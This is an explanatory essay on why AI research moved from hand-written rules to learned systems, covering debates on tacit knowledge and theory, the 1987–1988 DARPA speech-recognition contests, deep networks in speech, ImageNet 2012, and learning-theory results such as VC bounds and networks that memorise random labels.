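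Even so, parts of an accountant's job look more like recognising faces. American law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and deciding whether a particular dinner qualifies takes judgement. The accountant may also have to read a crumpled receipt. A sensible tax program might therefore use a neural network to read the receipt and ordinary code to calculate the tax.

Piore, an economist at MIT, distrusts this way of dividing up work, because much tacit knowledge concerns how the tasks fit together. He bases this partly on years of watching factories install new machines. The engineers who designed a machine run it first, then gradually hand it over to workers with less formal training. The workers come to understand it in their own way but find that understanding very hard to explain, and they often alter the machine to suit themselves. At Horndal, a Swedish ironworks,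 productivity rose by an average of 2% a year for fifteen years with no new investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed this to learning by doing.

If Piore is right, the assumption that examples exist is less safe for factory work than for face recognition. A photograph with a name under it contains nearly everything needed to learn to recognise a face. A recording of one worker's movements leaves out what the rest of the team was doing, and the way of working it captures may have changed by the following year.

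### What a learning method has to assume

On this argument, engineers can do without a theory of how to do the task. Some enthusiasts go further and say that engineers need no theory at all. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) collects such statements. One, from a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the standard use of machine learning in science as searching a large dataset for patterns without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know. Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal and argues that no learning can meet it.

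The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. No number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, so anyone who generalises from what they have seen has to assume something more. The same problem arises for a spam filter that checks for just two words, "click" and "meeting". A message can contain both, neither, or only one of them, which makes four kinds. Suppose the training mail includes no message with both words, and within each of the other three kinds, all the messages have the same label. Two rules then fit the training mail perfectly, differing only in whether they label a message with both words as spam. The training mail gives no basis for choosing between them. A filter that adds up a weight for each word can still classify such a message, because its designer assumed that the evidence from separate words can be added together.

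David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, published in 1996, generalise this point. If every pattern the world could follow is equally likely, no learning method predicts new cases better than any other on average. A method succeeds only when its inductive bias suits the patterns that actually occur.

Andrews shows that people bring in theory when they decide what to predict, collect and clean the data, design and train the model, and judge the results. Her example of doing this well is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Its designers gave it related sequences along with the target sequence, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins as templates, and had it represent a protein through the relationships between pairs of amino acids. Andrews contrasts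 AlphaFold 2 with a project that promoters said bypassed theory and critics called statistical malpractice.

The criticism is sound, but its definition of "theory" is very broad, covering any knowledge or concept of the thing under study. DeepMind's team had plenty of theory in that sense. They lacked a practical way to calculate the shape from the sequence, and the argument for learning rests on this narrower gap. Andrews's evidence does rule out the enthusiasts' version of the argument. Learning can fill in what a theory leaves out, but how well it does so depends partly on what the builders already know.

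### A theory of the task and a theory of the method

People who say that nobody understands AI can mean three things. Engineers may have no theory of the task, as with recognising faces. They may have no theory of why their learning method finds good solutions, and mathematicians have only a partial one for deep networks. Or they may be unable to explain what goes on inside a particular trained system. Engineers can lack any one of these kinds of understanding and still have the others.

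| System | Can people state how to do the task? | Do they know why the method learns? | Can they read the finished system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tax calculator | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Graham's word-counting spam filter | No | Yes, from probability theory | Yes, word by word |
| Deep network that recognises faces | No | Partly | Very little |
| Deep network that calculates tax | Yes | Partly | Very little |

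Graham had no theory of what makes a message spam, but anyone could open his filter and look up the probability it assigned to "ff0000". Jelinek's speech recogniser at IBM also worked from counts that a person could check. The missing-theory argument therefore supports learning in general, but not neural networks in particular, which are much harder to inspect. The people who chose them must have had another reason, such as better results.

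### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that building AI without understanding it was a bad habit of the whole field. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the network work. He added that someone who does not know how an AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good. This part of the objection concerns safety and applies whether or not the AI is capable.

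He also made a point about engineering. It is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. You need the concept of lift. He listed five popular plans for getting round the need to understand intelligence:

- run neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- wait for the internet to become complex enough to think
- enter a huge number of common-sense facts
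- scan a human brain and copy it
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection

The plan to enter common-sense facts is more or less Lenat's, so Yudkowsky was objecting to knowledge-encoded systems as much as to learned ones. He compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners memorised what they could do with acids and found the work hard until chemistry made it easier.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating the future of AI with him at the time, replied that some systems may be just a mass of details, which people can master only by mastering the details. Halevy and his colleagues soon said much the same about English. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI would have to inherit large chunks of what people already know. Neither man recommended training on raw text,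 but language models have since acquired much of that knowledge this way.

Critics think this history has refuted Yudkowsky's point about engineering, because people often build things they do not understand. The Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted them. The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, and their builders cannot explain in any detail how the systems reach their answers. *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, 2023) quotes another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, in which he remarked that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years. But in a 2023 TED talk, he said he expected companies that kept scaling up such systems to end up with something smarter than humanity.

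His defenders dispute that he predicted failure. He wrote in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that the belief that one can build AI without understanding it "is not necessarily false", and that copying a brain or evolving an AI would work eventually. He also said that the thirty years of failure did not justify any particular conclusion. They read him as attacking bad reasons for confidence, such as a loose resemblance between networks and brains, and warning that systems nobody understood would be dangerous. Others concede that he was wrong about the timing, but add that neural networks looked unimpressive to almost everyone in 2008.

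The defenders are right that he did not rule neural networks out. But he named two plans as certain to work, and running neural networks on a brain-sized computer was not one of them. Other readers took the essay as a claim about what would succeed. LessWrong reran the essay with a summary from the site's wiki. According to that summary, anyone who wants "actual progress" needs to truly understand what they are making. On that reading, the essay was wrong, because much progress came without that understanding.

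This does not weaken the safety point. The Montgolfiers could do without the right theory because they could see whether a balloon rose, and they sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before any people. Trial and error can replace theory when failures are visible and recoverable. Yudkowsky worried about an AI whose first serious failure might be neither visible nor recoverable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, and that attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends. They still think people could understand intelligence in principle. Scientists have often been wrong to call something beyond explanation. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought living things needed a "vital principle"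 beyond physics and chemistry. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes, yet people can also design nuclear reactors, which would be surprising if every task needed its own mechanism. Some questions that sound hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, already have mathematical answers.

This does not commit them to the view that anyone will ever make sense of a particular network. They point out that people understand fire even though nobody can say which ember will float off a burning log first. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of the supplement, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in it meant. With language models, researchers have to work backwards. Models of 2024 tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger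 than 9.9, and a laboratory called Transluce examined a small one to find out why. The question strongly activated parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 11 does come after 9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

*On AI "Black Boxes"* starts from similar facts but draws a different lesson. It treats neural networks as emergent orders, organised systems that develop without a central organiser, and argues that there will always be limits to explaining them. On this view, it is a mistake to expect a rational explanation of every complex system. But even if today's networks are hopelessly messy, there could still be a tidy theory of intelligence that nobody has found.

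### Learning what people had already written down

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that nobody could have written rules for recognising faces or speech. But he objects that people now use learning even where explicit knowledge exists and those who have it are happy to share it, a trend he calls "Polanyi's revenge". He has heard of companies that convert their standard operating procedures into data so that a system can relearn them. He thinks a new employee who similarly ignored all advice and worked everything out by observation would be extremely inefficient.

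His other main example is weaker. A system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the cube follows simple rules. Those rules define which turns are possible, but not which ones to make. Hobbyists have written methods that solve any cube, but these usually take far more turns than necessary, so a learned system could still discover shorter solutions. The operating procedures support his argument better, though he calls that evidence anecdotal, and it does not show how common the practice is.

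Kambhampati also thinks the habit makes systems less safe. For instance, a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma was easily misled by the marks surgeons draw on the skin next to harmless moles. A dermatologist could have explained in one sentence that the ink means nothing, but the program had no way to use that explanation.

One reply is that human brains are neural networks of a kind, and people learned to exchange explicit knowledge, so learned systems may learn to do so too. Kambhampati answered "Perhaps", but not soon. Language models have since strengthened this reply, because a company can now give a model its manual as ordinary text and tell it to follow the instructions. The model may still make mistakes that a hand-written program would not.

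Learning from records can also make sense when a manual exists, because the manual may not describe what people do. Piore's factory workers departed from the engineers' methods, sometimes for the better. This argument applies to office routines that have drifted from the handbook, but not to tax, where the law determines what is correct, however common a mistake is.

### What the argument can explain about the field

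The argument shows that learning was a reasonable choice for certain tasks, but it does not show that anyone chose it for that reason. People could not explain how they recognised faces in 1950 either, and Turing had already proposed teaching machines instead of programming them. Since that gap in understanding persisted for sixty years, it cannot by itself explain why the field changed when it did. Over that time, examples became more plentiful and methods more powerful. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" emphasises computing power rather than missing theories.

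The argument from a missing theory better explains which tasks changed first. If the lack of a theory mattered, learning should have taken over early in speech and vision, which people do well but struggle to explain, and late or never in work such as payroll and tax. Speech and handwriting recognition did change early, and companies kept their "business logic" in rules. But speech and images are also easy to record in bulk, so an explanation based on data predicts much the same order. The cases Kambhampati complains about are more informative, because people used learning even though a theory was available. A missing theory can't explain that choice, though convenience, fashion or the wish to use one set of tools for everything might.

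Halevy, Norvig and Pereira provide better evidence of motive because they published their reasons while the change was under way. But they were only three people, and their company had an unusually large collection of text, which gave them a strong reason to favour data.

Hindsight can also make a theory seem harder to develop than it was. Once most researchers stop writing rules for a task, the rules stop improving, and the lack of a complete set starts to look like proof that nobody could have written one. Mainstream parsing research moved to statistics during the 1990s, so the lack of a complete hand-written parser today is weak evidence of what another thirty years of work on rules would have produced.

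## Contests between designed and learned systems, 1987 to 2012

Researchers cannot test how hand-written parsers would have developed if they had received the research money in the 1990s, but they have sometimes tried designed and learned systems on the same task in the same year, while both kinds still had active supporters. The best-known cases are the American government's speech-recognition tests of 1987 and 1988, the experiments that brought deep networks into speech recognition from about 2010 to 2012, and the ImageNet image-recognition contest of 2012.

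### How a hidden test works

The organiser of a contest collects inputs with their correct answers, gives some to the entrants and holds back the rest, because a program can get every known example right by storing the answers and still be useless on new ones. Each entrant builds a system, runs it on the hidden inputs and submits the output for marking. The use of datasets as benchmarks dates from the 1980s, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021).

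Speech researchers mark the output by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose somebody says "How many ships were in Galveston May third" and the program writes "How many ship were in the Galveston third". The spoken sentence is close to one of the test sentences in Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). The output has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word, so its error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The measure is crude, because dropping "the" counts as much as dropping the name of the port.

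John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's speech recogniser, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists used to dismiss hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". Without a contest, supporters of each method could keep choosing examples that suited them and deciding for themselves what counted as success. In a contest, somebody else chooses the examples, and the entrants agree on the score before they know who will do well. Even a crude score can then settle an argument that nothing else could, without the entrants having to agree on how speech works.

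Luck still plays a part when the test is small. If a system's true error rate is e and the test has n words, its measured rate will typically be off by about:

√(e × (1 − e) / n)

One of the 1987 speech tests had 832 words. At an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a typical error of about one percentage point, and the difference between two such systems has a typical error of about one and a half points. The real uncertainty is larger, since a program that gets one word wrong often gets the next wrong too. A lead of a point or two on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

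### Carnegie Mellon against BBN, 1987 and 1988

DARPA's task consisted of questions and commands about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University and BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took different approaches to it.

DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, includes a description of how Carnegie Mellon's program found words. The program divided the sound into stretches and labelled them as particular vowels, stops and so on, with a probability for each label. Then it located the centre of each syllable, because a word cannot begin or end there, and matched the labels against a dictionary of pronunciations. More than 150 hand-written rules expanded the dictionary to cover the ways people run sounds together. One rule allowed an "ee" between a consonant and another vowel to become a "y", so that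 "Columbia" could end in either "bee-a" or "bya". The researchers also set limits on how long each sound should last. An "s" shorter than 50 milliseconds or longer than 250 counted against the word.

BBN's program, BYBLOS, was a hidden Markov model like the one Jelinek's group had built at IBM. It also had a hand-made dictionary, but it learned the sounds from recordings, with separate models for the same sound when its neighboring sounds differed. The "b" in "Columbia", for example, follows an "m" and differs slightly from the "b" in "about". BBN's staff only had to supply the words each speaker had said, and the training procedure worked out which stretch of the recording belonged to which sound.

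Koch and Peterson report that BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat the rule-based program in 1987, to everyone's surprise. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model won decisively.

The 1987 result is hard to interpret because the two programs were tested under different conditions. Pallett, the government scientist who prepared the tests, notes in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988) that BBN's program transcribed 100 sentences from four people whose voices it had trained on. Carnegie Mellon's program, ANGEL, transcribed a different 100 sentences, from ten people, under the conditions for systems that have to work for any speaker. BBN's own final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), estimates that a system makes two to three times as many errors on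 unfamiliar voices. If ANGEL lost by only a little, it may have been the better program.

Scoring was also loose, since *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) allowed each laboratory to use its own scoring software. Entrants could also choose their own grammar, meaning restrictions on which words could follow which. Some grammars drew on a collection of sentences that included the test sentences, which gave the systems information about the test. The closest to a like-for-like comparison was a test in which three visitors went to both laboratories and read 30 sentences each into the microphone. Pallett's bureau circulated those results only among DARPA's researchers.

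The choice of grammar affected error rates more than any change of recognition method in these years. Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988), in *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system*, tested the same program with three grammars. With a grammar that allowed an average of about nine possible next words, the error rate was 1.4%. With a "word-pair" grammar, which allowed about 60, it was 7.5%. When any word could follow any other, it was 32.4%.

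By June 1988 the organisers had fixed most of these problems. All systems received the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, whether or not they had trained on those voices. *June 1988 Benchmark Tests* records that the word-pair grammar became standard, and that systems meant to work for any speaker trained on the same 2,880 sentences from 72 other people. But Pallett's account of this test mentions no rule-based entrant, and Koch and Peterson give no scores for the one they describe. The hidden Markov model may well have won decisively, as they say, but the margin is unknown.

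Carnegie Mellon's own choice is better evidence, because the laboratory had written 150 pronunciation rules and had good reasons to prefer them, but it put its later effort into a statistical system, Sphinx. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy recalls that his group had explored both a knowledge-engineering approach and a statistical one. Sphinx was a hidden Markov model, and in 1987 it became the first program to recognise continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary for any speaker. *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* describes its test set of 150 sentences, which combined the March 1987 sentences used to test ANGEL with some from that October.

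| System | Voices | Error with word-pair grammar | Error with no grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYBLOS, October 1987 | Familiar | 7.5% | 32.4% |
| BYBLOS, 1988 test | Familiar | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| Sphinx, as published in 1990 | Unfamiliar | 6% | 29% |

The Sphinx figures come from *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, 1990). Between the two BYBLOS tests, BBN rewrote the program for workstations that ran it about ten times as fast, so the team could add more measurements of the sound and try many more settings. Some of the improvement therefore came from faster computers.

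BBN also tested hand-written pronunciation rules by adding some to BYBLOS. The rules gave each word an average of about two pronunciations instead of one, and to the researchers' surprise the program got worse. Every extra pronunciation made a word easier to confuse with other words. The learned sound models already covered most of the variation in pronunciation, and more finely than a rule that replaces one sound with another. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from Sphinx, and according to Schwartz and colleagues its performance "improved dramatically".

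This evidence is more informative than the contest, because everything else in the program stayed the same. Written knowledge remained useful for stable facts, such as which sounds make up a word. Both BYBLOS and Sphinx still relied on a dictionary and on the linguists' list of sounds, and Reddy describes Sphinx as a learning system that used human knowledge. Written knowledge did harm when it described details that the recordings could supply.

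### Deep networks against Gaussian mixtures, about 2010 to 2012

Twenty years later, hidden Markov models were the established method, and the dispute was now over one of their parts. A recogniser cuts a recording into frames about a hundredth of a second apart and estimates how likely each possible sound is to produce each frame. The standard tool for this was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the frames belonging to a sound as a sum of bell-shaped curves. Training sets the position, width and weight of each curve, so this was already a learned system.

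The curves worked best on inputs that did not vary together, and the raw loudness values of neighbouring pitches do. Engineers had therefore designed a compact set of measurements, called cepstral coefficients, that remove most of this overlap. A deep network does not need the inputs in that form. It takes a window of around eleven frames and estimates the probability of each of several thousand sound states. Dividing by how common each state is converts this into the quantity that the hidden Markov model needs:

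P(frames given state) is proportional to P(state given frames) / P(state)

The rest of the recogniser stayed the same. Engineers even used an existing Gaussian system to produce the new method's training labels, which marked the state each frame belonged to.

Researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton and colleagues, 2012). The table gives word error rates, except for Bing, where it gives the percentage of sentences with a mistake.

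| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Deep network | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard phone calls, first test set | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard phone calls, second test set | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | |
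| Google voice input | 5,870 | | 12.3% | 16.0% (far more hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | |

Each laboratory ran both methods itself, without an independent evaluator, and could have taken more care with the new one. But Microsoft, Google and IBM had spent years tuning their Gaussian systems, and the networks still made fewer errors on every task, from 7% fewer on broadcast news to 32% fewer on Switchboard. On Switchboard, the deep network also did slightly better than a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech, so a difference in data cannot explain its lead.

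The Switchboard experiments also tested some of the changes separately. On the second test set, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) got 26.0% of words wrong when given one frame at a time, worse than the Gaussian system's 23.6%. Adding the neighbouring frames reduced the network's error rate to 22.4%. A network with seven hidden layers and about the same number of weights, 45 million, got 17.1% wrong. Most of the gain over the Gaussian system therefore came from depth rather than size, although the deep network had also been trained without labels first.

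Researchers then found that deep networks did better with the energy in each frequency band, a simpler measurement, than with cepstral coefficients. Engineers had designed the extra step that produces the coefficients to help Gaussian mixtures, but it discarded information that a network could use.

### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling in the late 2000s. They gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to check what was in them. The ImageNet contest used 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. In 2012 entrants received about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and another 50,000 for checking their progress. The organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 test photographs.

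Each photograph had one official label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain a bowl and a spoon. Entrants could therefore make five guesses per picture, and the main score was the top-5 error:

top-5 error = pictures whose official label is not among the five guesses / all test pictures

Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%. The winning team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, scored 15.3% with a network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, scored 26.2%. On 100,000 pictures, chance accounts for only a fraction of a percentage point, far less than the gap of almost eleven points between the two teams. The best 2012 entry that used designed features did no better than the 2011 winner, which had scored 25.8%.

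Both teams' systems turned pixels into a description of the picture and the description into a label.

| Stage | University of Tokyo | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Measure small patches | SIFT and three other hand-designed descriptors | Filters learned from the labelled pictures |
| Combine patches into a description of the picture | Fisher vectors, based on a Gaussian mixture fitted without labels | Further learned layers, with fixed steps that shrink the image |
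| Choose a category | Linear classifiers trained on the labels | A final layer trained on the labels |
| Parts that a labelling mistake could correct | The classifiers | All eight layers |

SIFT is a descriptor that David Lowe published in 1999. It divides a patch of the picture into a four-by-four grid. In each cell it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Lowe chose this design so that the numbers would change little when the lighting changed or the object moved slightly. A Fisher vector then summarises thousands of such patches by recording how they differ from the patches in a typical picture.

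AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Four more convolutional layers combined the results, and three fully connected layers turned them into a probability for each category. The network had about 60 million parameters, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Backpropagation used the network's errors to adjust the weights in every layer, including the filters applied directly to the pixels. Training could adjust only the classifiers in Tokyo's system, so if SIFT had discarded the detail that separates two breeds of terrier, more labelled data could not recover it.

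Nobody entered a system with hand-written recognition rules, and Tokyo's classifiers and Gaussian mixture were both learned. The contest therefore compared two kinds of learned system, one using features designed by people and the other using features learned in training. It is not evidence about expert systems. The Toronto team still based some design decisions on knowledge of photographs. They applied the same filters across the whole picture, which assumes that an edge means much the same anywhere in it. They also trained the network on mirror images, because reflecting a photograph does not change what kind of object it shows.

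During training, many of AlexNet's first-layer filters became detectors for edges at particular angles, which is close to what Lowe had designed SIFT to measure. Others responded to patches of colour. The similarity to SIFT suggests that much of AlexNet's advantage lay in its later layers.

### Which ingredient won

AlexNet differed from Tokyo's entry in its features, size, use of computing power and training tricks, and comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of any one difference. The Toronto team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), includes several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system and measure the effect. Some of the results come from the 2010 version of the contest, whose test labels were public.

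| Addition to the network | Reduction in top-5 error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Averaging the guesses of five networks | 1.8 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each picture | 1.3 |
| Twice as many filters, spread over two graphics cards | 1.2 |
| Rescaling each filter's output by its neighbours' | 1.2 |
| Two more networks with extra ImageNet training data | 1.1 |
| Overlapping regions when shrinking the image | 0.3 |

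These add up to 6.9 points. If the effects are additive, a network without any of them would have scored about 22%, still four points ahead of Tokyo, which had also averaged several classifiers. The effects probably overlap, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that these refinements alone did not win the contest. The extra training data accounts for about one point of the lead.

Depth mattered here too. Removing any of the middle layers raised the error on the first guess by about two percentage points, although each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters.

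The paper gives no figures for two other important ingredients. One was random crops and reflections, which multiplied the training pictures. The other was dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training. When either was left out, the network fitted the training pictures too closely and did much worse on new ones. Tokyo's system might also have gained from altered pictures. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield and colleagues tried this with both methods and found that Fisher vectors improved about as much as networks did, though the networks remained well ahead.

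A win on one set of photographs might also depend on its peculiarities. Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test pictures according to the original instructions. The systems' accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Sharif Razavian and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to isolating the effect of the features. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet, removed its final layer and used the output of the remaining layers to describe each picture. They fed these descriptions to a simple linear classifier, much as earlier teams had done with Fisher vectors, for other tasks such as recognising indoor scenes and species of bird. This method usually beat systems whose features specialists had tuned for the task. The classifier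 was no more sophisticated than before, so the improvement came from the features. But learning those features had taken more than a million labelled pictures and days of computing, which the specialists' features had not needed.

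## What mathematical theory said about learning

AlexNet won on ImageNet, but its scores gave no reason to expect similar networks to keep winning. By then, mathematicians had been studying learning for half a century and had proved a good deal about what networks can represent and how well results on training examples carry over to new cases. Their proofs gave researchers little reason to choose a network with 60 million weights, and some reason to avoid one.

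### What networks can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem, which Koch and Peterson list among the attractions of multi-layer networks at the time. Take any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a network with one hidden layer of N units,

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

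for which |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x. Each w is a list of weights, and σ is an S-shaped function like the one in the spam unit. In other words, one hidden layer with enough units can imitate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes.

The theorem does not specify how large N has to be or how to find the weights. Hardt and Recht note that finding the best weights for even a simple two-layer network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though training often goes well in practice. Since one hidden layer is enough, the theorem gives no reason to prefer deeper networks. It also gives little reason to prefer networks over other methods, because polynomials can approximate continuous functions just as closely.

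Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems are equally neutral. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a method A trains on some of them. Average its error on the remaining inputs over every possible way f of labelling them all:

average over all f of error(A, f) = 1/2

The theorem holds because, whatever A predicts for a new input, half of the labellings that agree with the training data give that input the other label. This is equally true of a deep network, a coin toss and a set of hand-written rules, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer learning over writing knowledge down.

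Unlike most of those labellings, however, real data are not pure noise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists regularities that many kinds of data share. In most languages, for example, a few words account for much of any text, and images and sounds both have structure at several scales. The theorem does not identify which method suits data with these regularities.

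### From training examples to new cases

The generalisation gap is a program's error rate on new cases minus its error rate on the examples at hand. If somebody fixes the program before looking at n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This is the situation in a hidden test. With ImageNet's 100,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.004, so an entrant's true error rate was very probably no more than 0.4 percentage points above its score. The guarantee holds however the program works, so researchers could trust AlexNet's result on that kind of picture without any theory of neural networks.

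Training is harder to analyse, because the method picks its rule after using the labels, and with enough rules to choose from, one of them will fit by luck. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to allow for this. They measured the capacity of a set of rules by the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can split three points in all eight ways but can never do so for four, so their capacity, or VC dimension, is 3. For a set of rules with capacity V, the gap for every rule in the set is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most:

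√((V × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Leaving out the logarithms, this grows like the square root of capacity over examples. A spam filter that weighs ten words and has a bias has a capacity of 11. Trained on 8,000 messages, it gets √(11 / 8,000), or about 0.04, which is reassuring. AlexNet had 60 million weights and 1.28 million training pictures. If its capacity was at least 60 million, the result is:

√(60,000,000 / 1,280,000) ≈ 7

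An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper limit of 7 is useless, and including the logarithm raises the limit to about 26. Even without the logarithm, lowering the limit to 0.1 would take 6 billion labelled pictures.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that limited capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a method without such a guarantee may still do well on the data it is actually used on. Many statisticians nevertheless expected a model that fitted its training data perfectly to do badly on new data.

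### Why theory favoured support vector machines

In the mid-1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which, as Koch and Peterson recount, combined good results with mathematical guarantees. Given examples labelled +1 or −1, a support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

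Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the margin γ is 1/‖w‖. The problem is convex, so any method that keeps improving its solution reaches the same best one. Training a neural network offered no such assurance, and it took what Koch and Peterson call "art-like fiddling" and often several attempts.

The guarantee also depends on the margin rather than the number of weights. If no example is longer than D and the margin is γ, Hardt and Recht give the capacity as D²/γ². With D = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is 100, whether each example has a hundred numbers or a million. With 60,000 training examples, the rough bound is √(100 / 60,000), or about 0.04. Researchers could therefore expand the inputs into a huge number of features and still have a useful bound if the margin was wide. They did this with a kernel, a formula that compares two examples without listing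 their features.

It is uncertain how much the guarantees mattered to the people choosing a method. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, told Koch and Peterson that methods became fashionable through a mix of theoretical appeal, performance and hype. If theory had determined the choice, vision researchers would have had no reason to leave support vector machines for deep networks after 2012.

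### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that the problem was more than a loose formula. They trained networks on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every training label with a random one.

| Network | Weights | Training labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
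|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels had no relation to the pictures, so accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. Yet the networks memorised all 50,000 labels with the same training settings and only modestly more training time. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

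The convolutional network's gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although its size, its training method and the number of pictures were the same. An explanation based only on those three factors would predict the same gap in both cases, so it cannot be right. Regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely, could not explain the smaller gap either. Turning off the two techniques tested on this network lowered its test accuracy by only about three points.

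### What later work has explained

Part of the answer is which solution training reaches when many fit the data. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for a training example whose correct answer is 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. If both weights start at 0, every training step changes them by the same amount, so training ends at (1, 1). This pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit, even though nothing explicitly required small weights.

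Hardt and Recht prove that this can be enough for linear models. Under certain conditions, the chance of an error on a new case is at most R² × ‖w‖² / n, where R is the length of the longest example. If the labels follow a real pattern, the weights can stay small as examples accumulate, so the bound shrinks. If the labels are random, the weights have to keep growing, which cancels the benefit of more data. The bound therefore distinguishes real patterns from random labels, as any explanation of Zhang and colleagues' experiment must, but nobody has a general proof of the same kind for deep networks.

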